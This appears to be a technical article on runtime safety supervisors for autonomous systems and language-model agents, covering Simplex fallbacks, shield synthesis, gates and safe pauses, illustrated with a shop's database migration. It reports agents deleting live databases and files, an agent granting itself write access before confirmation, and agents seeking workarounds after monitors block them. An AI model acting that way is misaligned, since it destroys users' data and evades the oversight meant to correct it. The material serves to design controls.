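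The 30-minute limit applies to each freeze separately, so an agent that gets control back after every rollback could freeze the shop's orders for 20 minutes, take 10 minutes to roll back and start again, all day, without breaking a rule. A latched design that waits for the owner's permission would prevent this. SOTER's liveness condition also sets no deadline for the fallback, which only has to succeed eventually. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticizes existing fallback designs for this and builds a recovery deadline into the fallback. Its method applies to systems that linear equations describe well, and a database migration is not such a system.

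### Retraining the policy while the fallback is in control

In the original Simplex design, a policy that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed switched off until a person re-enabled it. If the policy gets control back unchanged, it may make the same mistake. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues retrain the policy while it is switched off.

While the fallback controls the system, the neural network continues to propose actions, but they are not executed. Software simulates where each proposed action would have taken the system one step later. An action that would have led outside the recoverable region receives a large penalty, and any other action receives a score for performance. The network trains on these results. It regains control either when it completes a set number of simulated steps without triggering the switching condition, or when the system is far enough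 from the switching boundary.

The team tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 rounds of retraining. The team also tested the network without a supervisor from 1,000 random starting points, before and after retraining. The number of runs that triggered the switching condition fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

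A second experiment used a deliberately undertrained controller in a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with diabetes. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Insulin is a hard case because no controller can remove an excessive dose from the body. The fallback can only switch off the pump, so the supervisor has to block the dose before the pump delivers it.

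A policy can become entirely dependent on its supervisor if the supervisor only corrects its actions during training. On an inverted pendulum, the team trained some networks by replacing each unrecoverable action with a safe one and training on the replacement. When they tested these networks without the supervisor, all 1,000 runs ended in an unrecoverable action. Networks that had been penalized for proposing unrecoverable actions produced none.

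Retraining the policy does not change the safety proof. Neural Simplex still needs a verified fallback, full knowledge of the state and a model that predicts the next step. Phan and colleagues retrain the policy so that the fallback is needed less often. If the retraining failed completely, the system would be just as safe but much slower.

### Replacing the verified fallback with a stored plan

Proving that a fallback works from every state in a region can be very difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) drop this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, or machines under computer control.) Their design allows a fallback that can be wrong, such as another neural network.

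At each step the policy proposes a command. The fallback then builds a plan that begins with that command and ends in a backup set, for example with a car parked at the roadside. The supervisor simulates the plan. If every state in it is allowed, the supervisor stores the plan and carries out its first command. If the plan fails the test or the test takes too long, the supervisor discards the new plan and carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

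In the proof, the supervisor starts with a safe plan. At each step, it either follows that plan or replaces it with another that has passed the test, so it always has a safe plan, whatever the policy and the fallback propose. Mehmood and colleagues point out that safety alone would be trivial, because a supervisor could reject every new plan. They therefore prove a second theorem, which shows that the policy's commands always go through under three conditions: the policy only issues commands from which recovery is possible, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the supervisor accepts every safe plan.

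They tested the design on simulated F-16s that fly towards each other across a circle. The fallback used neural networks meant for avoiding collisions between two aircraft, which the team applied to larger groups. With three aircraft and the networks alone, two aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other. The supervisor enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, and with it the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the supervised aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart and formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

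Black-Box Simplex replaces the claim that a safe fallback exists for a whole region with the weaker claim that a safe plan is known for the current state. It still assumes that the supervisor can predict consequences correctly, and depends on this assumption more heavily because it relies on a new prediction at every step. It also needs a safe plan at the start.

The shop could use a version of this in which the agent writes a rollback plan before each step and the supervisor tests it. The supervisor wouldn't have to trust the plan any more than the agent's other output. But it would need a faithful simulation of two databases, the shop's software, and the customers. If the simulation left out new customers, for example, the test would not reveal that a plan lacked the copy-back step.

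### One tool call can skip every warning state

The SOTER proof treats the policy as a black box, with one exception. Desai and colleagues say that designers must know the set of all possible actions and a limit on how far those actions can move the system in 2*D* seconds. For the car, the maximum acceleration sets that limit. Before a crash becomes certain, a car that is driving safely therefore has to pass through states where danger is near but the fallback still has time to act.

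A language-model agent often has access to a *shell*, a text interface that runs any command its account permits. Suppose the agent in the shop has an unrestricted shell on both servers. During copying, a single command can delete the original database and permanently lose the uncopied records. After the copy is complete, a single command can delete both databases. Some possible action therefore breaks the first rule within any look-ahead, however short, so the switching condition is true at every check and the safer set is empty. If the fallback is in control at the start, it never gives up control. The theorem still holds and the shop is safe, but the database is never moved.

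More frequent checks don't help, because there is no intermediate state to detect. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the coding agent Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a deletion attributed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At that average rate, a supervisor that checked the disk every second would have found more than 450 files missing at its first alarm. It might have saved most of the files, but it could not have enforced a rule that no file may be lost.

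*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes a case in which the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. A supervisor that watched only the contents of the database would have detected no problem until the destructive command ran.

Separating an untrusted model from a trusted checker is therefore not enough for the guarantee. *ADMITBench* (2026), which tests language models' advice on running industrial plants, borrows this separation from Simplex but explicitly does not claim Simplex's formal guarantees.

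*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) raises the broader objection that nobody can list in advance all the ways such agents could fail. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it matters less for the SOTER proof, which depends on a list of the agent's possible actions, not its reasons for choosing them. An agent may misread an instruction in unlimited ways and still have only six tools. If it has an unrestricted shell, however, its possible actions can't be listed either.

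### Restricting the tools

One remedy is to give the agent fewer and weaker tools, so that the worst case is tolerable. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) illustrates this with an agent that diagnoses faults in a safety-critical system. The agent may read measurements but not change them, and it may run simulations in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the real system. It may operate equipment only through reversible settings with upper limits. Budgets also stop endless chains of calls.

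A cap on each purchase can restore the limited step size that the proof needs. Suppose an agent may spend at most $10,000 a day and no single purchase can exceed $500. If two purchases could go through before the supervisor takes over, then, by the same calculation as for the drone's battery, it has to switch once the total passes $9,000.

The cap has to cover every agent that draws on the same budget. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives the example of two agents that each follow the rules but spend at the same time and together exceed a $100,000 budget. Its remedy is a single component that has access to the whole state and must approve both agents' proposals. Similarly, SOTER's guarantee holds for combined modules only if no two of them control the same output.

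The shop's owner could replace the agent's shell with separate tools that freeze orders, copy a batch of records to the new server, compare the databases and request the switch. The agent would have no tool for deleting the original. The worst it could then do is freeze orders and waste time, which the timed switching condition deals with.

The drawback is that the agent can no longer finish the job, so somebody else has to delete the original and send the emails. Engineers also have to build the narrow tools and make sure that each one does only what its description says. Some necessary steps remain dangerous however narrow the tool is. For example, a customer can be told they have no account within seconds of a single call that connects the shop to an incomplete copy.

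### Inspecting each proposed action

The other remedy is to hold each call until the supervisor has checked it. The supervisor then needs to predict the effect of that call instead of the worst effect of any possible action. Neural Simplex and Black-Box Simplex already work this way, as does the basic algorithm in Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial. An agent could keep a powerful tool and use it whenever the call is harmless.

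*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) applies the idea to agents that try a different approach after a tool fails. Its software, ARGUS, attaches safety requirements to the effect of an action, so they still apply if the agent switches tools or rewrites its plan. Before the agent may change a file, ARGUS checks that a separate, byte-for-byte identical copy of the original exists. A call to a backup tool doesn't count as evidence. In the shop, the same principle would require comparing the two databases before the switch, even if the copying tool reports success.

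A refusal can also help the agent continue. In a worked example from He and colleagues, an agent tries to skip a required check. Their software blocks the call and returns a list of the actions available at that point. The agent then performs the check.

A supervisor that inspects commands before they run has to predict their effects, which is hard for shell commands. A short command can download and run another program, and no method can predict in every case what an arbitrary program will do. Even a plain deletion can have unexpected effects. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the 48,000-file loss to junctions, which are folders that point to other folders. A supervisor that read only the text of a command could approve deleting one folder without detecting that this would also delete the contents of another. The software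 by He and colleagues checks whether a tool's result matches its specification and stops the job if it doesn't, but only after the tool has run.

The supervisor also needs a timer and the ability to interrupt a running command, because time passes between the calls it inspects. Suppose it approves a copying command at minute 12 and the command runs for 15 minutes. Minute 20 then passes with no new call to inspect. If the copying command has locked the original database, the rollback may not be able to start on time. The SOTER drones crashed because their recovery did not start on time.

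The inspection also takes time. If comparing the two databases record by record takes 8 minutes, the copy must finish by minute 12, or the supervisor will have to start the rollback before it has finished checking the copy.

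## Shields and the rules they can enforce

A supervisor that inspects every call before it runs needs a way to determine which calls to block. Deleting a database can be harmless at one point in a job and disastrous at another, so a hand-written list of dangerous calls isn't enough. In *shield synthesis*, designers supply a finite model of the system and a safety rule, and software computes which actions the shield should allow in each state.

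Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Shield Synthesis*, for hardware too complex to verify. Their example is a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may respond to car sensors, pedestrians' buttons, neighbouring lights and the weather, but only three rules matter for safety. The two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other.

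The shield sits between the controller and the lights and changes a signal only when necessary to enforce the rules. A fixed table can enforce the first two rules. For the third, the shield has to remember which road last had green. The team planted a bug that made the controller skip the all-red moment if the last car left the farm road at a rare point. In a fraction of a second, their software generated a shield from the three rules alone, so the same shield works with any controller.

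### A game against the environment

The software treats the future as a game between the system and its environment. In each round, the system chooses an action, and the environment chooses any response the model considers possible. The system wins if play continues forever without a rule being broken, and otherwise the environment wins. Treating the environment as an opponent lets designers account for every response in the model, whether or not they believe the environment is hostile.

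The *winning region* contains the states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. The software finds it by working backwards from failure:

1. Mark every state that breaks a rule as losing.
2. Mark any other state as losing if, for every action the system could take, the environment has a response that leads to a losing state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new. The unmarked states are the winning region.

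The shield then allows exactly the actions that keep play in the winning region however the opponent responds. Every winning state has at least one such action, because otherwise step 2 would have marked it as losing. The shield therefore never runs out of safe actions, and play never reaches a violation. The winning region is the finite counterpart of the viability kernel, with an opponent added. According to Bloem and colleagues, the computing time grows linearly with the number of states and transitions in the game.

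In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the method to learned policies. One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Users draw up to 1 litre per second, and an open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The designers didn't have to work out when opening the valve is safe, because solving the game gave them the limit. The solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nobody draws any.

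### The database job as a game

In the shop's migration, the system's moves include comparing the databases, switching the shop to the copy, deleting the original and rolling back. The environment determines whether the copy is complete, and it can do so as late as the point where the answer matters. This delay models the fact that nobody knows whether the copy is complete before the comparison.

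Suppose the copy is finished but unchecked. If the agent deletes the original, the copy may turn out to be missing 400 records, which breaks the first rule. If the agent compares the databases instead, it finds any missing records while the original still exists, and the system can handle either result. The state is therefore in the winning region, but deletion is not a safe action there. Once the comparison has passed, deletion can no longer lose a record, so the shield allows it. The software derived the requirement to compare before deleting from the rule against losing records, so the owner did not have to write it.

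The clock adds deadlines. Suppose, as before, that a comparison takes 8 minutes, the switch 3 and the rollback 10. Working backwards from minute 30 gives the last minute at which the system can still win:

| Copy, with orders frozen and the original kept | Last winning minute | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, according to the comparison | 27 | The switch reopens orders in 3 minutes |
| Unfinished, unchecked or incomplete | 20 | Only the rollback is certain to reopen orders safely |

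Another pass adds the comparison deadline worked out earlier, so the shield blocks any comparison that would start after minute 12. At minute 13, nothing has gone wrong and the shop can still be saved, but the agent can no longer finish the move within this freeze.

In the Simplex design, engineers choose a fallback and prove where it works. A shield has no separate fallback, because any action that stays in the winning region is acceptable. Between minutes 20 and 27, for example, a supervisor with only the scripted rollback would have abandoned the job, but the shield still allows the switch to a copy that has passed the comparison. Within the same model, the winning region contains the recoverable region of every fallback. The disadvantage is that the safe action may be one that nobody has tried in practice, unlike the old control laws in the Boeing 777.

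Writing the model is hard, even though a game of this size is easy to solve. If the model allows a rollback to take an hour, the environment wins from every state in which orders are frozen and the copy has not passed the comparison, so the shield never lets the agent freeze orders. If the model assumes 10 minutes and a rollback takes 15, the guarantee fails. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into the game by counting any behaviour that the model rules out as a win for the system. For simple simulated worlds, software can write the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates one from a grid-based game with a single command, but no such source exists for a shop's databases and customers.

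### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses. A *preemptive* shield gives the policy a list of safe actions, and the policy picks one. For a language-model agent, this could mean hiding the deletion tool until the comparison has passed. A *post-posed* shield replaces the policy's choice if it is unsafe. It works with a finished policy that was not designed for a shield, but the replacement may be useless for the task. To reduce this problem, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

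Bloem and colleagues' shield has to replace a bad signal at once, because a circuit must produce an output at every step. A supervisor of software agents can often refuse an action and request another. In Baheri and Wei's tests, an agent had to obtain confirmation before changing a production file, but a small language model kept giving itself write access before getting confirmation. When the shield blocked that call and prompted the model for another, the model obtained the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 percent.

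Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. They wanted to prevent violations both during and after training. They concluded that a post-posed shield must stay on after training, because the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions. The pendulum networks that trained on corrected actions had the same weakness.

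### When every action carries some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In many settings this leaves the policy with almost no allowed actions. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed *probabilistic shields* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Their software calculates how likely each action is to lead to a violation. The usual version of the shield blocks an action if it is much riskier than the safest one available. In the paper's Pac-Man experiments, the shield reduced the number of training episodes by orders of magnitude.

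*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't keep the total risk below a limit. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are models in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities.) In one of the paper's examples, the last of three steps has an unavoidable 10 percent chance of failure. At each of the two earlier steps, the policy can choose a safe action or one with a 10 percent chance of failure. One risky choice brings the total risk to 19 percent, and two bring it to 27.1 percent.

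Suppose the owner accepts a 20 percent chance of failure overall, and the shield allows any action with up to twice the minimum risk. At each of two steps, the risky action carries a 19 percent chance of failure from there on, while the safest action carries 10 percent. The shield allows the risky action both times, and the overall risk exceeds 20 percent because the shield doesn't account for the risk it has already allowed.

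A shield with a memory can enforce the risk limit, but only by interfering with some policies that are within it. Heck and colleagues prove this with a case that amounts to a coin toss between two situations. In each situation, one action is safe and the other is certain to fail, and the owner accepts a 50 percent risk of failure. A policy that takes the unsafe action in only one situation is acceptable, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. When a policy chooses the unsafe action after heads, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done after tails. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with an acceptable policy. If it allows the action, it has to block the unsafe action after tails, which interferes with a policy that is unsafe only there.

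For every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a case like this in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. When the limit is zero, a classical shield does both.

There are several possible compromises. A *pessimistic* shield treats unseen paths as the worst case. It enforces the limit, but in tests it allowed no more than a classical shield. An *optimistic* shield treats unseen paths as the best case. It never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it cannot guarantee that the limit holds. Designers can also build a shield from logs by adding one permitted choice at a time and checking after each addition that even the worst permitted policy stays within the limit. They can safely extend such a shield between runs but not during one, because changes made during a run can add up to a policy that breaks the limit.

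Baheri and Wei give a guarantee of this probabilistic kind for agents that use tools. Their software uses logs to estimate how often each call leads from one state to another, with a margin of error. It then calculates an upper limit on the risk of harm over a fixed number of calls for any policy behind the shield. The calculation works backwards from harm, assuming the worst permitted action and the worst probabilities within the margin at each step. If the assumptions hold, the limit is valid with 95 percent confidence, and the other 5 percent allows for logs that were unrepresentative by chance. On a small grid where the true probabilities were known, the calculated limit was 7.2 percent and the true worst-case risk was 0.9 percent.

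The margin matters most for actions that the logs don't contain. In the file-system test, the logs covered 4,000 episodes in which a careful agent never took a dangerous route. A shield that used the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities certified zero risk, and an adversary then caused harm in every trial. Baheri and Wei's shield allowed for any outcome that engineers had listed for an unobserved action. It prevented the harm while blocking only 4.2 percent of the possible combinations of state and action. It also blocked steps that do no damage themselves, such as gaining write access before confirmation. The guarantee fails if the engineers leave a possible outcome off the list.

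### What a gate can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any gate, however good its model. Ray identifies them, assuming that the gate receives a correct answer to every factual query. The gate must be *sound*, meaning that no sequence of calls it allows ever breaks the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it never alters a sequence that obeys the rule.

Ray's theorem is that a gate can meet both demands only if the rule is a *safety property* and the gate can recognize a good history. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point, after which no action can repair it. "Send nothing after the user withdraws access" is a safety property, since the first forbidden message breaks it permanently. A history is good if it contains no such violation.

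One direction of the proof constructs the gate, which tracks the history and refuses any call that would make a good history bad. For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some infinite sequence of calls breaks the rule, even though after any finite number of calls it was still possible to continue in a way that obeys it. A transparent gate has to allow each call, because the calls so far could still be part of a sequence that obeys the rule, so it allows the entire sequence that breaks the rule.

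Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to allow or block it immediately, before it is clear whether a confirmation will follow. If the gate blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed. If it allows the payment, the money is gone and the agent may never confirm. No one can ever say that the rule has been broken, because the confirmation could still arrive. A monitor could enforce the rule if, unlike the gate, it could hold payments back until the confirmation arrives.

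Designers can sometimes replace such a rule with a safety property. A gate can require confirmation before payment, or block every other call between a payment and its confirmation. An agent that never confirms would get stuck under the second rule, but it wouldn't break it. Similarly, a gate in the shop can block any email about the move until the copy has passed the comparison, but it can't ensure that customers eventually receive one.

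The 30-minute limit falls outside the theorem for a different reason. Ray judges a history by the effects of the agent's calls, and a blocked call has no effect. The shop's freeze can last longer than 30 minutes while the agent does nothing, so a gate that can only refuse calls cannot enforce the limit. The supervisor also needs a fallback that reopens orders.

### Rule sets that no software can check

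Before using a set of rules, an engineer would like to know whether it can ever block anything, because a rule with a mistake in one of its conditions may never apply. Ray proves that, for sufficiently rich rule languages, no algorithm can answer this question for every set of rules.

No algorithm can compute the winning region for every rule set if the rules can use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so for any program, someone could write a rule set that blocks something only if the program eventually stops. Computing the winning region for all these rule sets would require deciding whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do. Enforcing the rules is still easy, because the gate only has to update two counters after each call, but designers who want a shield have to restrict their rules.

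Ray identifies a restricted language for which the check is possible. Its counters only go up, its rules compare each counter only with a fixed number, and each recipient or account has its own counters. The analysis can then ignore exact totals above a cap, since every total above $500 has the same consequence under a $500 limit. It also only has to follow one recipient to find out whether payments to any recipient could exceed the cap. The language can express spending caps, quotas, login before access, and a ban on messages after access has been withdrawn. It can't express a rule that the shop never issues more refunds than it has received orders, because that rule compares two counters.

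### Agent systems and the next call

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 put such checks in front of language-model agents. AgentSpec gives developers a language for writing rules that apply while an agent runs. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) classes it with engines that evaluate each call in isolation, so it checks the next call and computes no winning region. ShieldAgent uses probabilistic logic to reason about policies. Ray groups both systems with guardrails that combine a rule language with a checker and report how often agents broke the rules. Unlike a winning region, which covers every agent, such a count is evidence only about the agents tested.

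Nguyen's *VerAct* separates a language model that proposes actions from a symbolic program that verifies them. The constraints include medication limits, financial thresholds and prerequisite steps. In 28,080 episodes with four language models, the system completed 80.1 percent of tasks and broke no constraint. If the episodes were independent, this would rule out a violation rate above about 1 in 9,000 for similar tasks. Guardrails that relied on generated code had a success rate of only 15.4 percent. When language models checked their own actions, performance fell by 41 percent, mostly because the models got confused about time and made arithmetic errors. These results support keeping the checker separate, but they don't show whether it looks beyond the next action, because an agent stuck where every useful action would break a constraint also records no violation.

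Tether, from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, deals with shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict. It runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back network requests, and records the effects. If the rules permit them, Tether applies them to the real system. Otherwise it discards them.

The rules depend on labels that follow the data. Suppose an agent may upload a public report to a website but not a confidential inventory. If the agent copies the inventory over the report, the report file is labeled "sensitive", and Tether blocks the same upload command that it allowed before the copy. The label also follows the data through any number of intermediate files.

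Like AgentSpec, Tether checks one command at a time, but its designers used Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, to prove in advance that seven guarantees hold for every permitted sequence of actions, however long. One is that secret data never leave the local network. People and a language model wrote Tether's rules, rather than solving a game to find the largest safe region. The proofs confirm that no permitted action leads out of the region those rules define, much as a barrier certificate does for a fallback.

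Checking only the next call is enough here because a blocked command changes nothing, and none of the seven guarantees can fail while the agent does nothing. If waiting is always safe, every state that breaks no rule is also a winning state. During the shop's freeze, waiting isn't always safe. A gate that checked only the next call could approve a database comparison at minute 15, since the comparison itself does no harm, and by minute 23 it would be too late to roll back.

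When Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and interfered with 4.7 percent of the harmless runs. Claude Code's built-in monitor, which relies on a language model, caught 91.6 percent of the attacks and interfered with 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. Tether's scope excludes attacks that can be detected only by understanding the content, such as malicious changes to a file the agent is allowed to edit. It also excludes database queries, which Tether can block but not analyse, so Tether could not supervise the shop's migration without a new model of what those queries do.

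The proofs also depend on unverified software that translates a command's recorded behaviour into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". When the team tested an early version against a hostile agent, 40 percent of the agent's attacks succeeded, partly because the software missed some ways of linking files. After two rounds of repairs, none of the attacks succeeded.

Computing a winning region for an agent requires a formal rule and a formal model, and language models may not be reliable enough to write them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. It also finds that runtime monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

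In one study in the review, agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, even with 94 percent of unsafe actions blocked, because they found other unsafe routes. A shield that had computed the winning region would also block those routes, provided its model included them. But it might not help the agent finish the task, because it only has to leave one safe action available, which may be to give up.

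## The safe fallback for a language-model agent

An agent that gives up can still leave harm behind, such as the shop's frozen orders. Some other behaviour then has to take over, and the safety proofs hold only if that behaviour meets demanding conditions.

### What the proofs require

The fallback must be safe when started from any state in which the supervisor may call it. Desai and colleagues' theorem covers the whole safe set, including states that rarely occur. Supervisors tend to call a fallback in these rare states, because something has usually gone wrong by then. An engineer may have tested the shop's rollback script on two healthy databases, but the script may have to start with a full disk, a half-written copy or a command that is still running.

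The fallback must also be available in time, which it was not in the SOTER drone crashes. A fallback script can also be late, for example if its password has expired or it has to wait for a server that the agent is overloading.

The fallback must also be independent of the policy's faults. An agent with administrator access to the machine that holds the rollback script could overwrite the script by mistake. Two components can also fail together without interacting if they contain the same error. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the digital controls of nuclear plants, the main worry about such joint failures is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is to build the backup differently. A second copy of the agent's language model would likewise be a poor fallback, because it could misread an ambiguous instruction exactly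 as the first did.

### Six candidates for the database job

Suppose that 15 minutes into the freeze, the agent asks to switch the shop to the unfinished copy. The supervisor blocks the call. The owner could have chosen any of six fallbacks for when this happens.

| Fallback | What follows | The shop keeps its rules if |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call | The agent tries something else | the agent itself finds a safe way out in time |
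| Stop the agent | Orders stay frozen | something else reopens orders |
| Ask the owner | The agent waits, and orders stay frozen | the owner starts the rollback by minute 20 |
| Run the rollback script | Orders reopen on the original at minute 25 | the script works from this state |
| Restore a snapshot | The database returns to an earlier saved state | the snapshot is complete and something else reopens orders |
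| Use a learned recovery policy | A second model chooses the next calls | the second model chooses well |

After a refusal, the agent that has just proposed a dangerous action also chooses the next step. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, observe that blocking monitors generally stop only individual actions, and that agents keep searching for workarounds at machine speed. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, refused several requests. The agent carried on with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

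Stopping the agent takes effect immediately and needs no judgement. If the supervisor controls the tools, no fault in the language model can prevent it. But stopping is safe only when waiting is safe, which is not the case at minute 15.

A snapshot is a saved copy of an earlier state. If the shop's snapshot dates from an hour before the freeze, restoring it erases every customer who registered in that hour, which breaks the first rule. Restoring it also leaves orders frozen, because the freeze is set in the shop's software, not in the database.

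Engineers could come closest to verifying the script, because it is short and follows fixed steps. But they would have to prove that it works from every state the agent can create, which is infeasible if the agent has an unrestricted shell. Removing tools from the agent also makes the fallback easier to verify.

### When doing nothing is safe

Refusing, stopping and asking are safe only if nothing bad happens while the agent does nothing. This is true when every possible harm comes from the agent's own calls. For example, an agent that edits a separate copy of a document can safely stop in the middle of a word. Tether's guarantees about files and secrets cover harms of this kind. For jobs where these are the only harms, it is reasonable to assume, as Baheri and Wei do, that a HALT action ends the episode safely.

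The premise fails when a job is half done. Suppose the shop's website and its automatic email system both read the customer database, and the agent has to switch each of them to the copy with a separate call. If the supervisor stops the agent between the two calls, new customers register on the copy while the email system still uses the original. Those customers may then get an email saying they have no account. In that case the pause has broken the third rule, even though both calls were harmless.

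A running deadline, such as the limit on the freeze, has the same effect, as does a service that other people depend on. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests backed up and the delays added to the congestion. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anything, but it can block a street that an ambulance needs. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over and park, which is a better fallback than waiting at a junction.

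*ADMITBench* treats a pause as an action like any other. An adviser to a chemical plant may recommend holding, verifying a reading or escalating to someone with more authority, and any of these can be right when the evidence is poor. But the evaluation can also fail a recommendation for unsafe delay, since a reactor that has lost its cooling keeps heating up in the meantime. The evaluator fixes how far ahead to look, so the adviser can't make a delay appear harmless by choosing a shorter period.

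### Designing safe pauses

Engineers can respond by designing the job so that every pause is safe. For the shop, they could make four changes:

- The agent copies the data while the shop stays open, and software forwards each new change to the copy. The shop then has to freeze orders only for the final comparison and the switch, which take 11 minutes at the speeds assumed earlier.
- The freeze expires. The shop's own software reopens orders on the original after 15 minutes unless the switch has begun.
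- A single tool switches every program that uses the database, or none of them.
- The original stays in place for a month, and the email to customers goes out last.

If the gate still requires a successful comparison before the switch, the supervisor can now stop the agent between any two calls without breaking a rule. The safety argument depends on the expiry and the switching tool, not on a rollback script. Each is a short program with one purpose, so engineers have a realistic chance of verifying them.

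The details can still be wrong. The freeze needs an exception for a switch that has begun, because otherwise it could expire halfway through and the original would take orders that never reach the copy. But with that exception, a switching tool that hangs would keep orders frozen forever, so the tool needs its own time limit and must undo a partial switch when the time runs out.

A pause that is safe for an hour may not be safe for a month. If nobody resumes the job, the disk that stores the forwarded changes eventually fills up. In some settings, such as driving at speed or giving a patient insulin, no long pause is safe. The larger difficulty is that engineers have to know the job in advance to prepare a safe pause for it, and people want general-purpose agents partly for jobs that nobody has planned.

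### A recovery policy learned in simulation

For cases where nobody has written a fallback, Pandya and colleagues train one. Their method starts from a failure margin *ℓ*, a number that turns negative when the system breaks a rule. For a car it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The *safety value function* is

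*V*(*z*) = max over policies of ( min over times *t* of *ℓ*(*sₜ*) ),

where *z* is the agent's internal summary of what it has observed and done, and *sₜ* is the state of the world at time *t*. This is the value that the grid computation gave for the car and the wall, except that it depends on the agent's summary instead of the exact state.

A related function, *Q*(*z*, *a*), gives the smallest margin to expect if the agent takes action *a* now and the safest available actions afterwards. The monitor allows a proposed action if its *Q* is positive. Otherwise, the fallback takes the action with the highest *Q*. Because both use the same function, the monitor learns to intervene while that fallback can still keep the system safe, as a switching condition must.

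The team trained *Q* by reinforcement learning in simulators, starting from a small open language model with about a billion parameters. The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, can supervise different agents without access to their internals.

In the first simulation, a car moves past obstacles at a constant speed, and the model steers left, right or straight ahead based on a written description. The table shows how often each system reached the goal safely when it chose every action.

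| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact knowledge of the car's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's judgements of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of a controller with privileged information. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative, because GPT-5 was given almost no time for reasoning and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

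Next, three Llama agents drove the simulated car, and the guardrails intervened only when their monitors predicted failure. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a filter modelled on LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail, which they retrained to predict whether the next step would end in failure. This filter could only respond by stopping. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. The car has no brakes, so nobody could actually have stopped it. The filter's success rate was no higher than the unsupervised agents'. Any test that ends when the agent stops has this flaw. A test of the database job that ended at minute 15 would record no violation, although orders were still frozen.

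The team then gave the filter a recovery policy trained on labels from the privileged controller. This policy had reached the goal in 81.9 percent of runs when it drove the whole way, but it hardly improved the success rate as the filter's fallback. The filter had learned to recognize only actions that lead to a collision in the next step, so by the time it intervened, the car often had no room to turn.

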